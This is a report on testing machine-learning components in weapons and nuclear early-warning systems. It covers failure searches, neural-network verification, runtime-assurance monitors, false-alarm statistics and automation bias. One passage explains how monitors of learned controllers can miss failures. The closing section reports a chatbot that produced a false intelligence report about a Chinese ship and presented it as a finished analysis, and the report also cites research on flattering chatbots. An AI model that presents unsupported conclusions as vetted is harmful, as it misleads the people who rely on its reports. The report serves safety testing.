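The algorithm, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, arranges the possible choices as a branching tree. It spends most of its runs on branches that have scored well and some on new ones. It needs no information about the software under test, so it would work the same way on a neural network.

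The search started from 100 arrangements of two aircraft, drawn from a statistical model of American radar data, and found a near-collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft, it found near-collisions in 25 of 100 arrangements. In a separate comparison, random simulation with the same computing time found none. Some near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent one aircraft towards the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and approached one another without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

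Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Testers could compare a retrained recogniser with its predecessor in the same way to look for failures that the retraining introduced.

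The probability term suits airline traffic, where no one is trying to cause a collision. In weapons tests, it may steer the search away from the conditions an enemy would choose. For those conditions, testers could replace probability with an estimate of the effort and resources the enemy would need to create each one.

### From failures found to a failure rate

If a search for failures finds near-collisions from 18 starting positions in 100, that does not mean the system's failure rate is 18 per cent. In random simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about 1.7 times in 10,000, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure. The rate in random simulations also depends on which encounters are included, and it was 1.9 per cent in another set of 100,000 that was presumably much harder.

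Testers can reweight a biased set of simulated tests, much as they would correct for a test range with unusually clear weather. The method, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight:

failure rate = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ / qᵢ) × failureᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the conditions of test i occur in use, qᵢ is the probability that the test procedure selects them, and failureᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Suppose the sun is low behind the target in one mission in 1,000, but testers simulate this in half of their 1,000 runs. The recogniser fails in 100 of those 500 runs and in none of the others, so the raw failure rate over all 1,000 runs is 10 per cent. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the corrected estimate is 0.02 per cent.

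That estimate is less certain than it appears. The 500 failure-free runs in ordinary light show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate there is below 0.6 per cent, a limit 30 times the estimate. The testers concentrated on low sun, which occurs in one mission in 1,000, so they learned much less about how the system performs in the other 999.

An adaptive search makes the correction harder because q, the probability of choosing each condition, changes after every run and depends on all the earlier results. If the algorithm always chooses the condition that looks most likely to produce a failure, q is zero for every other condition and the formula fails. It is usually simpler to let the search find a failure, then measure how often it occurs using a separate random sample with weights fixed in advance. Either method gives a failure rate in the simulator, which testers still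 need to check against live tests.

### When a search finds nothing

The algorithm found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft searches. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether none was possible from those positions or the algorithm missed one. Testers can't apply the failure-free rule to these searches either, because the rule assumes that tests are chosen at random.

Some evidence of how much a search can miss comes from an annual contest between software tools that look for errors in neural networks and try to prove that none exist (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). One set of 60 problems contains errors that its designers hid from standard searches. The best tool found a genuine error in 45 of the problems, while the tools that came third and fourth in the main contest found errors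 in 7 and 13. A tester who used either of those two tools and assumed that a problem contained no error whenever the tool found none would have been wrong more than 30 times.

Testers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the system. If the search finds nine out of ten planted faults, finding none in the real system is fairly good evidence that the system has no faults of that kind, but poor evidence about kinds the testers didn't think to plant.

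### Proving a property for every input

When a search finds no failures, formal verification can show whether any exist in a given region of inputs. Engineers specify the region and a property that the output must have throughout it. A tool then proves that the property holds at every point in the region, finds a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or runs out of time if the problem is too hard.

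Neural networks are hard to verify because of their activation functions, the steps that let a network represent more than straight lines, according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018). Most of the network is simple arithmetic that standard methods handle easily. The common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases.

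The best current tools avoid most of these combinations by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = a − b

Suppose engineers want to prove that y is never negative. Since a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 0 and 0.5, these ranges alone allow y to be as low as −0.5, so they don't prove it. The tool then splits the region at x = 0.5. In the lower half, b is zero and a is at least zero, so y can't be negative. In the upper half, a is at least 0.5 and b is at most 0.5, so again y can't be negative. These two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. A large network may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

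The classic example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Each network took five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and selected one of five instructions. A typical property to prove is that a network doesn't output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

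*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that checked such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The tool gained much of its speed by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. Some of the original ACAS Xu problems still took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 standard problems in under two minutes each, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

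### What the tools can handle now

The contest had eight teams and 25 sets of problems in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and grew to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026. The table shows how the 2026 winner did on six of those 30 sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
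|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct kind of instruction across a range of flight states | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object recogniser | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny movement of the camera | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifiers of small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
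| Vision transformers, a newer design | about 70,000 | Same label after a change of one brightness step per pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after changes of up to 1 to 15 steps per pixel | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 for transformers some 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends largely on the kinds of arithmetic in the network and on how many neurons can switch between their two cases within the region. The rows also aren't directly comparable, because each set's proposers chose its problems in their own way. The transformer set's proposers, who also built the winning tool, had removed the easy proofs and most of the problems with known errors.

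Another tool reported proving all 200 transformer properties. A false result would be hard to catch because so few known errors are left in the set, and Ladner and colleagues recorded ten wrong or unsupported answers from that tool on other sets.

These results go well beyond the example in the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, a 10,000-neuron network that a tool verified in 2018. The most relevant progress for weapons may be in small controllers. One set of 12 problems was to determine whether a simulated machine that starts in a safe state will always stay in one. The winner proved this in six and refuted it in six. In another set, about a controller for a simulated drone, it proved stability in 68 cases and refuted it in 12. Such proofs cover the resulting motion as well as the controller's output. But in the drone problems, another small neural network approximates the equations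 of flight, so the proofs are only as reliable as that approximation.

Image classifiers that are easy to verify tend to be inaccurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained specifically to make proofs possible. On the standard set of small colour photographs, such a network labels about 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For about 35 per cent of the images, its label is provably right under any change of up to eight brightness steps per pixel. Lawrence Livermore's network was still about 74 per cent accurate under attacks of the same size, so networks can withstand known attacks far more often than anyone can prove they withstand every attack of that size.

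The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 contest gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer; the winner gave one. The runner-up, written mostly by an AI coding agent in two months, had none on record. Proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can matter close to a limit. The organisers eventually want every tool to output a proof that separate software can check. An armed force that relies on a proof for a weapon has good reason to demand that it be checkable in this way.

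### Why nobody can prove "this is a tank"

Engineers cannot prove that a recogniser labels every image of a tank "tank", because the statement to be proved would have to define which arrangements of pixels show a tank, and nobody can write that definition. Delseny and colleagues list specifying a learned component and verifying it as separate challenges. Faster tools help only with verification.

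Engineers therefore prove a weaker property, that the label stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given photograph. This doesn't establish that the label is right. If a recogniser mistakes an ambulance for a tank, a verification tool may well prove that the recogniser will make the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the photograph.

The regions are also very small. In the indoor-object set, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in about 33 billionths of a second.

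Some researchers avoid the problem by using a second network to generate the images. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, this network generates the view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two settings for the surroundings. Engineers can then state properties in terms of those four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. Several tools settled all 60 problems of this kind, proving that the steering stays close to a simple formula in 59 and disproving it in one. But the proofs cover only views that the second network can generate, so they don't apply to wet taxiways if it never generates one.

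Limits on a network's outputs are much easier to specify than the content of images. The Department of Defense notes that if analysts can identify which outputs would be dangerous, they can sometimes use formal methods to show that the network never produces them. For example, they could prove that a network steering a missile never commands a fin angle that would break the airframe.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

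If engineers can't prove that a component stays within safe limits, they may still be able to enforce those limits while it runs. In runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor checks the component and switches to a safe fallback when it detects a problem. For example, a learned controller might fly a drone while a short conventional program compares the drone's height with a map of the ground. If the drone gets too low, the program switches control to a basic autopilot, which climbs. In the AI-flown F-16s, the safety pilot is both the monitor and the fallback.

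A monitor works best when it checks something physical, such as height, speed or position. It can detect that the learned controller flew too low without determining why, and most of its test results remain valid when developers retrain the controller. Engineers can often verify the monitor by ordinary methods because it is small and follows written rules.

Monitoring a recogniser is harder because no instrument on the weapon measures whether the object in view is a tank, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs. The Department of Defense suggests checking whether the input or output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a very small change to the input would change the output. The component's own confidence isn't enough, as Simpson's target-recognition program showed.

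Runtime assurance also gives testers more to test. They have to check that the switch works in time, that the fallback can function in whatever situation it takes over, and that the two controllers don't cause problems by passing control back and forth. When a mission fails, it is harder to find out which part caused it.

### Eighty-eight tests instead of 598

Runtime assurance can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an armed force wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a drone's controller causes a crash in fewer than 0.5 per cent of flights. If the fallback always works, a crash requires the component to fail and the monitor to miss the failure:

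crash rate = f × m

Here f is the component's failure rate and m is the share of its failures that the monitor misses. If f is below 5 per cent and m is below 10 per cent, the crash rate is below 0.5 per cent.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|
| The whole system crashes in fewer than 0.5% of flights | 598 |
| The component fails in fewer than 5% of flights | 59 |
| The monitor misses fewer than 10% of the component's failures | 29 |

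Testing the two parts separately therefore takes 59 flights and 29 presented failures, or 88 tests in all.

Each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right may be only 90 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent takes 72 flights and 36 presented failures, which is still only 108 tests. If only the crash rate matters, the original 88 tests are stronger evidence than the 90 per cent figure suggests, because a system with a true crash rate of 0.5 per cent or more would pass both series less than once in 400 attempts.

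Finding the right 29 failures is the bigger problem. If the component fails in 5 per cent of flights, testers would need about 580 flights to see 29 failures, which would remove nearly all of the saving. To avoid this, they have to produce failures on purpose, by feeding the component corrupted data or by replaying failures from an adaptive search. The bound on m then applies only to those failures, but the drone will encounter others in use.

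Suppose the component is wrong but its output looks normal in a tenth of the failures presented in the tests and in half of the failures in use. This kind of failure then makes up five times as large a share in use as in the tests. Under the weighting bound for distribution shift, the monitor could therefore miss up to 50 per cent of failures instead of 10, and the bound on the crash rate rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

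For the same reason, testing the monitor on ordinary inputs is no use. A monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time may still miss most of the component's failures, especially if both depend on the same camera or training data. If developers retrain the component, it may fail in new ways, so testers need a new set of failures to test the monitor on.

### Decisions without a safe fallback

So far the fallback has been perfect. Let b be the probability that it fails when the monitor switches to it, and a the probability that the monitor switches although the component was working. The failure rate is then

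f × m + [f × (1 − m) + (1 − f) × a] × b

Suppose f is 5 per cent, m is 10 per cent and a is 5 per cent. If the fallback fails once in 100 uses, the whole system fails in about 0.6 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for the component alone. If the fallback always fails, the system fails in almost 10 per cent of cases. The monitor then makes the system worse, because switching to the fallback prevents none of the component's failures and causes failures in some cases the component would have handled correctly.

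For a flight path, b can be very low. A drone can climb, circle or fly home, and these actions are usually safe whatever went wrong with the learned controller. Engineers know the physics and can test the fallback repeatedly without waiting for the component to fail. A missile can't circle, but it may be able to turn towards an empty area or destroy itself.

When a system decides whether to fire, the usual fallback is to hold fire, and how well that works depends on the error. If the recogniser has mistaken an ambulance for a tank, holding fire prevents the harm, so b is practically zero. If an interceptor has one chance to stop a nuclear warhead, holding fire is itself the failure, so b is 100 per cent. Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, as the Department of Defense summarises it, requires a weapon to complete its engagement in the time the commander intended, obtain further orders or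 terminate the engagement. Termination is a workable fallback for an attack drone over a city, but for the interceptor it would let the warhead through.

When the monitor in a warning system flags the classifier's output as unreliable, a fallback of staying silent may miss a real attack, while a fallback of raising an alarm may report an attack that isn't happening. Waiting for more data uses up time that leaders may need. The usual answer is to pass the alert to a person, whose error rate then becomes b, and the guidebook tells testers to check that person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias. But the person may have little information beyond the data that the monitor already flagged.

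## Testing early-warning systems for an attack that has never happened

Someone judging a doubtful missile warning may have only a few minutes. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one launched from a nearby submarine can take less than 15 minutes. The warning system has to recognise a large nuclear attack the first time one happens, after decades without reporting one by mistake. Testers have no record of the system detecting such an attack, and false alarms at the highest level are so rare that measuring their rate takes decades.

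### From the satellite to the president

The American warning chain begins with satellites, mainly those of the Space Based Infrared System, that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. According to Lockheed Martin's *Space-Based Missile Warning, Tracking & Defense*, the company delivered six of these satellites for geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation. They carry both scanning and staring sensors. Software on the ground discards detections caused by fires and sunlight, then joins the rest into tracks.

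Ground radars detect the missiles some minutes later, once the missiles have risen above the horizon. The radars measure position and speed, which software can use to calculate where a warhead will land. Other computers combine the reports from satellites and radars. Officers judge whether the sensors are working and whether an attack makes sense given everything else they know. Their assessment goes to the president, who decides whether to launch nuclear weapons in response.

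The public evidence for machine learning differs a great deal from step to step.

| Step | Machine learning in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting satellite detections | In use, according to the developer | SciTec's statements about FORGE |
| Tracking by ground radar | Not publicly confirmed | – |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data | Planned | The Pentagon's request to industry |
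| Human assessment | Hinted at | Press account of a Pentagon memo |
| Decision to launch | A human must stay in the loop | US policy since 2022 |

FORGE, the new ground software, has not yet taken over the most critical work. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted it in September 2025, but the 2nd Space Warning Squadron runs the round-the-clock mission that Space Systems Command calls "no-fail". The command planned for FORGE to support that mission by early 2027. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that FORGE will also process data from a new generation of infrared satellites, the first two of which were due for launch in 2026. Any test record built with the old satellites will then be for a system with different sensors from the one in use.

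There is little evidence that AI is used in the human assessment. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that an internal Pentagon memo "hinted" at the use of Anthropic's AI in areas including nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This use could be anything from analysing radar tracks to summarising maintenance reports.

Official policy is clearest about launch. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" suggests that this covers warning as well as launch, but the policy still allows software to do most of the sorting, as long as a person takes part.

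### Launches that testers can observe

Testers have four main kinds of real data, including missile tests and space launches. Missile tests produce real exhaust plumes at known times, but usually only one or two at once, and from test ranges that satellite crews already watch. Space launches are more common, with over 250 orbital attempts in 2024, but most involve large, bright rockets leaving from well-known sites.

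Recent wars have added data from launches that were not staged as sensor tests. Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October 2024 and hundreds more in June 2025. These launches provide good evidence about detecting clusters of medium-range missiles, but much less than their number suggests, because missiles in one barrage share the same weather, region and sensor settings. If the correlation between detection results within a barrage is 0.1, 200 missiles provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, according to the clustering formula used earlier for seeker frames.

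The fourth kind of data is years of background recordings, which contain wildfires, gas flares, lightning and sunlit clouds but no attacks. Testers can use them to count false alarms, but not to measure how well a system detects attacks.

A large nuclear attack would look different from all of these. Hundreds of long-range missiles might leave silos, trucks and submarines within minutes of one another, while the attacker jammed the radars or tried to blind the satellites. The attack's size should make it easy to detect if the software's chance of finding each missile doesn't depend on whether it finds the others. With a 90 per cent chance of finding each of 200 missiles, for example, the software would have a 1 in 10²⁰⁰ chance of missing them all, and would almost certainly find at least 160.

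The system can therefore miss a large attack only through a common-cause failure, which tests with single missiles seldom reveal. The software might run out of processing capacity, or a learned component might mistake the attack for a false alarm. Suppose the archive contains several cases in which hundreds of hot spots appeared at once, all caused by sunlight or a sensor fault. A model fitted to the archive could learn to discard any such pattern, including a real attack, and still classify every recorded example correctly.

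Testers have to use simulation and surrogates to look for failures of this kind. They can paste simulated plumes into recorded infrared images and run the real software on the result, or overlay many recorded launches to imitate a larger barrage. Such tests are good at exposing overloads and bad rules for discarding data. They can't establish the probability of detecting a real attack, because the testers have chosen the attacker's plan, the jamming and the appearance of the plumes.

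The national-laboratory workshop on detecting secret weapons programmes, where examples are similarly scarce, recommended building expert knowledge into the models. Borders and colleagues report its conclusion that relying on data alone would lead to "spectacular failures in the wild". In missile warning, developers could require a track to accelerate as a rocket does. The system would then reject a sunlit cloud, even if it looked like a plume in one frame. Because the requirement comes from physics, it holds for an attack that nobody has recorded, but it can also reject a new kind of missile that flies differently.

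### Ten quiet years

A warning system's false alarm rate is how often it reports an attack when there is none. If false alarms arrive at random and none occurs in T years, the failure-free rule for systems that run continuously limits the yearly rate λ. At 95 per cent confidence:

λ ≤ −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Ten years without a false alarm show only that the rate is below 0.3 a year, or about one every three years. Showing that it is below one per century would take 300 years without a false alarm, and longer if one occurred.

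| False alarms seen | Upper bound after 10 years | Years needed to show less than one per century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 a year | 300 |
| 1 | 0.47 a year | 474 |
| 2 | 0.63 a year | 630 |
| 3 | 0.78 a year | 775 |

Adding satellites doesn't speed this up. If four satellites each watch a different region for ten years without a false alarm, they provide 40 satellite-years of data, and the bound for each satellite drops to 0.075 false alarms a year. But a false alarm from any one satellite is a false alarm for the system, so the system's bound is four times that, or 0.3 again.

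Testers can run new software through ten years of archived background recordings in a few days, provided the developers did not train it on those recordings. They can repeat the test after every retraining without waiting another decade. However, the archive still covers only ten years, no matter how many times testers replay it. Replay also cannot reveal faults in the satellites, cables and displays that the recordings bypass.

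An accuracy rate that sounds excellent can be far too low for early warning. Suppose the software examines a new picture every ten seconds, or about 3.2 million a year. If it wrongly reports an attack in one picture in a million, it will raise about three false alarms a year. Limiting false alarms to one per century would require an error rate of no more than one in 316 million pictures.

The count also depends on what qualifies as an alarm. After two serious errors in 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system and published *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In the 18 months to June 1980, officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command responsible for warning, held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor reports, nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to judge whether a report might be a threat.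 They took only a handful to the next level and had never convened a conference at the highest level, which is for an actual attack.

A sensor that triggers seven conferences a day may be working as designed, since crews want to hear about every launch. The danger lies in false alarms that reach the top level after people have filtered the reports, and that level has the fewest events from which to estimate a rate.

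### How often an alarm is real

Even a low false alarm rate can be high compared with the rate of attacks. Let a be the number of attacks per year, d the probability that the system detects one, and f the number of false alarms per year. The probability that an alarm is real is

a × d / (a × d + f)

Suppose an attack happens once every thousand years on average, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises one false alarm every ten years. It would then average 0.00099 real alarms and 0.1 false alarms a year, so about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

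| False alarms | Probability that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% |
| One in 10 years | 1% |
| One in 100 years | 9% |
| One in 1,000 years | 50% |

Better detection hardly changes these figures. Increasing d from 99 to 100 per cent raises the figure in the second row from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent. For 90 per cent of alarms to be real, the system would have to go about 9,000 years between false alarms, and confirming this would take about 27,000 years of observation.

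The attack rate in this example is an assumption, and nobody can measure it. Long-range nuclear missiles have existed for about 65 years and have never been used in an attack, so the 3/T rule puts the rate below about 0.046 a year. Even at that upper limit, with one false alarm every ten years, only 31 per cent of alarms would be real.

Leaders would also judge the same alarm differently in a crisis. If they put the attack rate at 0.1 a year, they would give the alarm an even chance of being real. That judgment is reasonable, but it makes false alarms most dangerous when tension is high. The other side's forces may also be moving and exercising more at such times, which could cause more false alarms.

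An overall accuracy figure can't replace separate rates for false alarms and missed events. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, software from the company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were right. These were forecasts of events rather than missile warnings, but 7,000 errors is about 19 a day, and the total doesn't show how many were false alarms, how many were missed events, or whether any mattered.

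### What a second sensor adds

The traditional safeguard against false alarms is to require confirmation from two sensors that work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a sunlit cloud that resembles a missile plume in satellite data shouldn't produce a missile track on a radar.

If the two sensors raise false alarms independently, at rates f₁ and f₂, and the radar has to confirm the satellite's report within a time w, joint false alarms occur at a rate of

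f₁ × f₂ × w

If two independent sensors each raised one false alarm every ten years, their false alarms would fall within the same 15-minute window once in 3.5 million years on average. Even two very poor sensors, each raising a false alarm every week, would coincide only about once in 13 years.

Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack reduces detection only slightly. If each sensor independently detects 99 per cent of attacks, both will detect the same attack 98 per cent of the time. The delay is more serious, because the warning must wait for the radar, which detects the missiles later. An attacker can also gain from destroying the radar, because the warning cannot be confirmed without it.

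Nobody could confirm a figure of one in 3.5 million years, and it holds only if the satellite's and the radar's false alarms are independent. They are not independent if some of the satellite's false alarms have a cause that also makes the radar report an attack.

| Share of false alarms with a shared cause | Joint false alarms | Probability that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 3.5 million years | 99.97% |
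| 1% | One in 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10% | One in 100 years | 9% |
| All | One in 10 years | 1% |

If one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, joint false alarms are about 3,500 times as frequent as they would be if none did. To show that the share is below 1 per cent, testers would need about 300 false alarms from the satellite, none shared with the radar. Collecting that many would take about 3,000 years at a rate of one every ten years.

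Engineers could use minor events instead. Officers evaluated about 100 possible threats a year in 1979 and 1980, and at that pace three years would supply enough cases. But a wildfire that briefly puzzles one crew may have little in common with whatever would make two sensors report an attack at once. Engineers therefore also have to look for shared causes in the design, by tracing every power supply, cable, clock and program that both sensors use.

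### One learned model for both sensors

A learned model that fuses satellite and radar data can detect attacks that a strict two-sensor rule would miss. If a new missile is faint on both sensors, neither may reach its threshold, even though the combined evidence is convincing. The fusion software that the Pentagon has asked industry for could offer this advantage.

The disadvantage is that the officers now receive both sensors' data through one piece of software. If it misreads the situation, its single output appears to be confirmed by two sources. Its false alarm rate is no longer the product of two small numbers, and testers can bound it only by running the fused system for a long time and applying the 3/T rule.

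A model could in principle learn when the two sensors are likely to be wrong together, but it would need examples of joint false alarms, and there are hardly any. Training on simulated attacks can even lead the model to ignore the radar. If every attack in the training data is strong on both sensors and every false alarm is weak on the satellite, the model can classify every example correctly using the satellite alone. It will then report an attack when the satellite signal is strong and the radar shows nothing.

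Testers can measure how often a model reports an attack when its sensors disagree. They can pair strong satellite signals with an empty radar picture, or a radar track with satellite data that shows no heat source. They can easily assemble thousands of these combinations from existing recordings. The results apply only to the disagreements that testers thought to construct.

A safer design would keep separate satellite and radar alarms, each with its own test record, and show officers both alongside the fused result. Officers could then see when the fused result indicates an attack but one of the alarms does not. The separate alarms protect less if both use models trained on the same simulated attacks, since those models may have learned the same errors.

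### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The best-documented false alarms all came from systems without machine learning. In the two American cases, the fault occurred between the sensors and the people using their data, at about the point where a learned fusion model would operate.

On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data from a test entered NORAD's live warning computer, and displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected a launch, and called off the alert within minutes. The Air Force then set up a facility for testing software away from the live system. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, examined the episode in *NORAD's Missile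 Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981).

On 3 June 1980 the displays at the bomber command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Again the sensor sites had detected nothing, and the displays at different headquarters didn't agree. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent computer chip. The computer constantly sent messages to show that the communication lines were working, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The failed chip sometimes replaced a zero with a two, and the messages had no adequate check for such errors.

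In both cases, a second sensor did not help the computers because the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors. It helped the officers only because they could bypass the computers and contact the sensor sites directly.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. *I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut*, David Hoffman's 1999 article in the Washington Post, gives Petrov's account. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed the satellite's error on the angle at which sunlight had reflected off high clouds.

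Petrov's account is one man's memory of a night 16 years earlier, and it doesn't show how close the Soviet leadership came to acting. People further up the chain of command could also have rejected the warning.

| Alarm | Cause | What exposed the error | Test that might have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in the live computer | Direct contact with sensor sites | Trying to make test data reach the live displays |
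| June 1980 | Failed chip, no adequate error check | Sensor sites, inconsistent displays | Deliberately corrupting messages |
| September 1983 | Sunlight on clouds | Officer's reasoning, no radar confirmation | Simulating the sun's angle over a full year |

Ordinary trials would probably have missed all three. Running the 1980 system for a year with a working chip would have produced a good record without revealing the missing error check. Engineers find such weaknesses by deliberately breaking parts and watching what reaches the displays. The 1983 fault would have shown up in background data only if the sun, clouds and satellite had happened to line up during the trial. But that alignment can be calculated, so an adaptive search over times, orbits and cloud heights might have found the fault in a simulator that modelled reflections properly.

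A learned classifier could have avoided the 1983 error if its training data had included many sunlit clouds. It could also have made the error worse by giving an unfamiliar reflection a very high score. Neither the 1979 nor the 1980 fault involved classification, so a better classifier would not have prevented them. A warning system's wiring and procedures need testing however good its classifier is.

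### People who agree with the machine

Petrov's case is the usual argument for keeping a person in the decision chain, but experiments suggest that many people in his position would have accepted the machine's output.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

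Professionals did no better in a related study. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down.

Time pressure seems to increase people's reliance on automation. In *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure* (2009), Stephen Rice and David Keller gave people an automated aid for a visual search and found that they agreed with it more often when they had less time. This is sensible if the aid is good, because a person can't do much better in a few seconds. But it also means that a person provides the least protection against the aid's errors when a decision is most urgent.

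Too many false alarms make people trust a warning system less. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms made people slower to respond when it sounded and less willing to rely on it when it was silent. Petrov's distrust of a new system helped him in 1983, but it would have been disastrous if the missiles had been real.

These experiments used simple aids, and chatbots may be harder to resist because they explain themselves fluently. Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found users relying on a language model's judgement even when the users knew it was wrong, a behaviour the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that flattering chatbots give users false confidence. Defense One also quotes a warning that experienced analysts may stop using the gut feeling they need to spot rare exceptions. Petrov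 described his own decision as a gut feeling. None of these studies tested trained warning officers with a simulated attack, so the size of the effect in a real warning centre is unknown.

The base-rate formula can account for a human reviewer. If officers accept 65 per cent of the machine's false alarms, as the students did, and all of its real ones, the share of accepted alarms that are real rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If they reject 95 per cent of false alarms but also 10 per cent of real ones, the share rises to 15 per cent. An armed force could measure both rates in exercises by showing officers simulated alarms without telling them which represent real attacks. The officers would have to see false alarms often enough to take them seriously, and they would know that no actual war depended on their answers.

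### The Chinese ship

A false intelligence report in spring 2026, though unrelated to missile warning, shows what can happen when people accept machine output in an alert chain. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning a response.

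AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified signals intelligence and open information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report, which one source called "entirely false". Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

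The analyst had combined signals intelligence and a manifest in one model, so the conclusion may have looked better supported than it was. A person who reads the two sources separately can check one against the other, but a later reader of the chatbot's output sees a single claim. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the AI presented the claim as a standard intelligence report, a format that would normally suggest an analyst had already weighed the evidence.

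Somebody found the error by going back to the underlying material, as NORAD's officers had done in 1979. Boarding a ship takes long enough to allow such a check, though this one came very late. Someone warned of incoming missiles may not have time for one unless the system already displays the separate sensor reports.

The case has limits as evidence. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither the chatbot's name nor the ship's actual cargo is public. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked inspectors general to investigate this and another reported AI failure. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. Two House Democrats have since cited the ship in a letter to the president about his use of chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI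 use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

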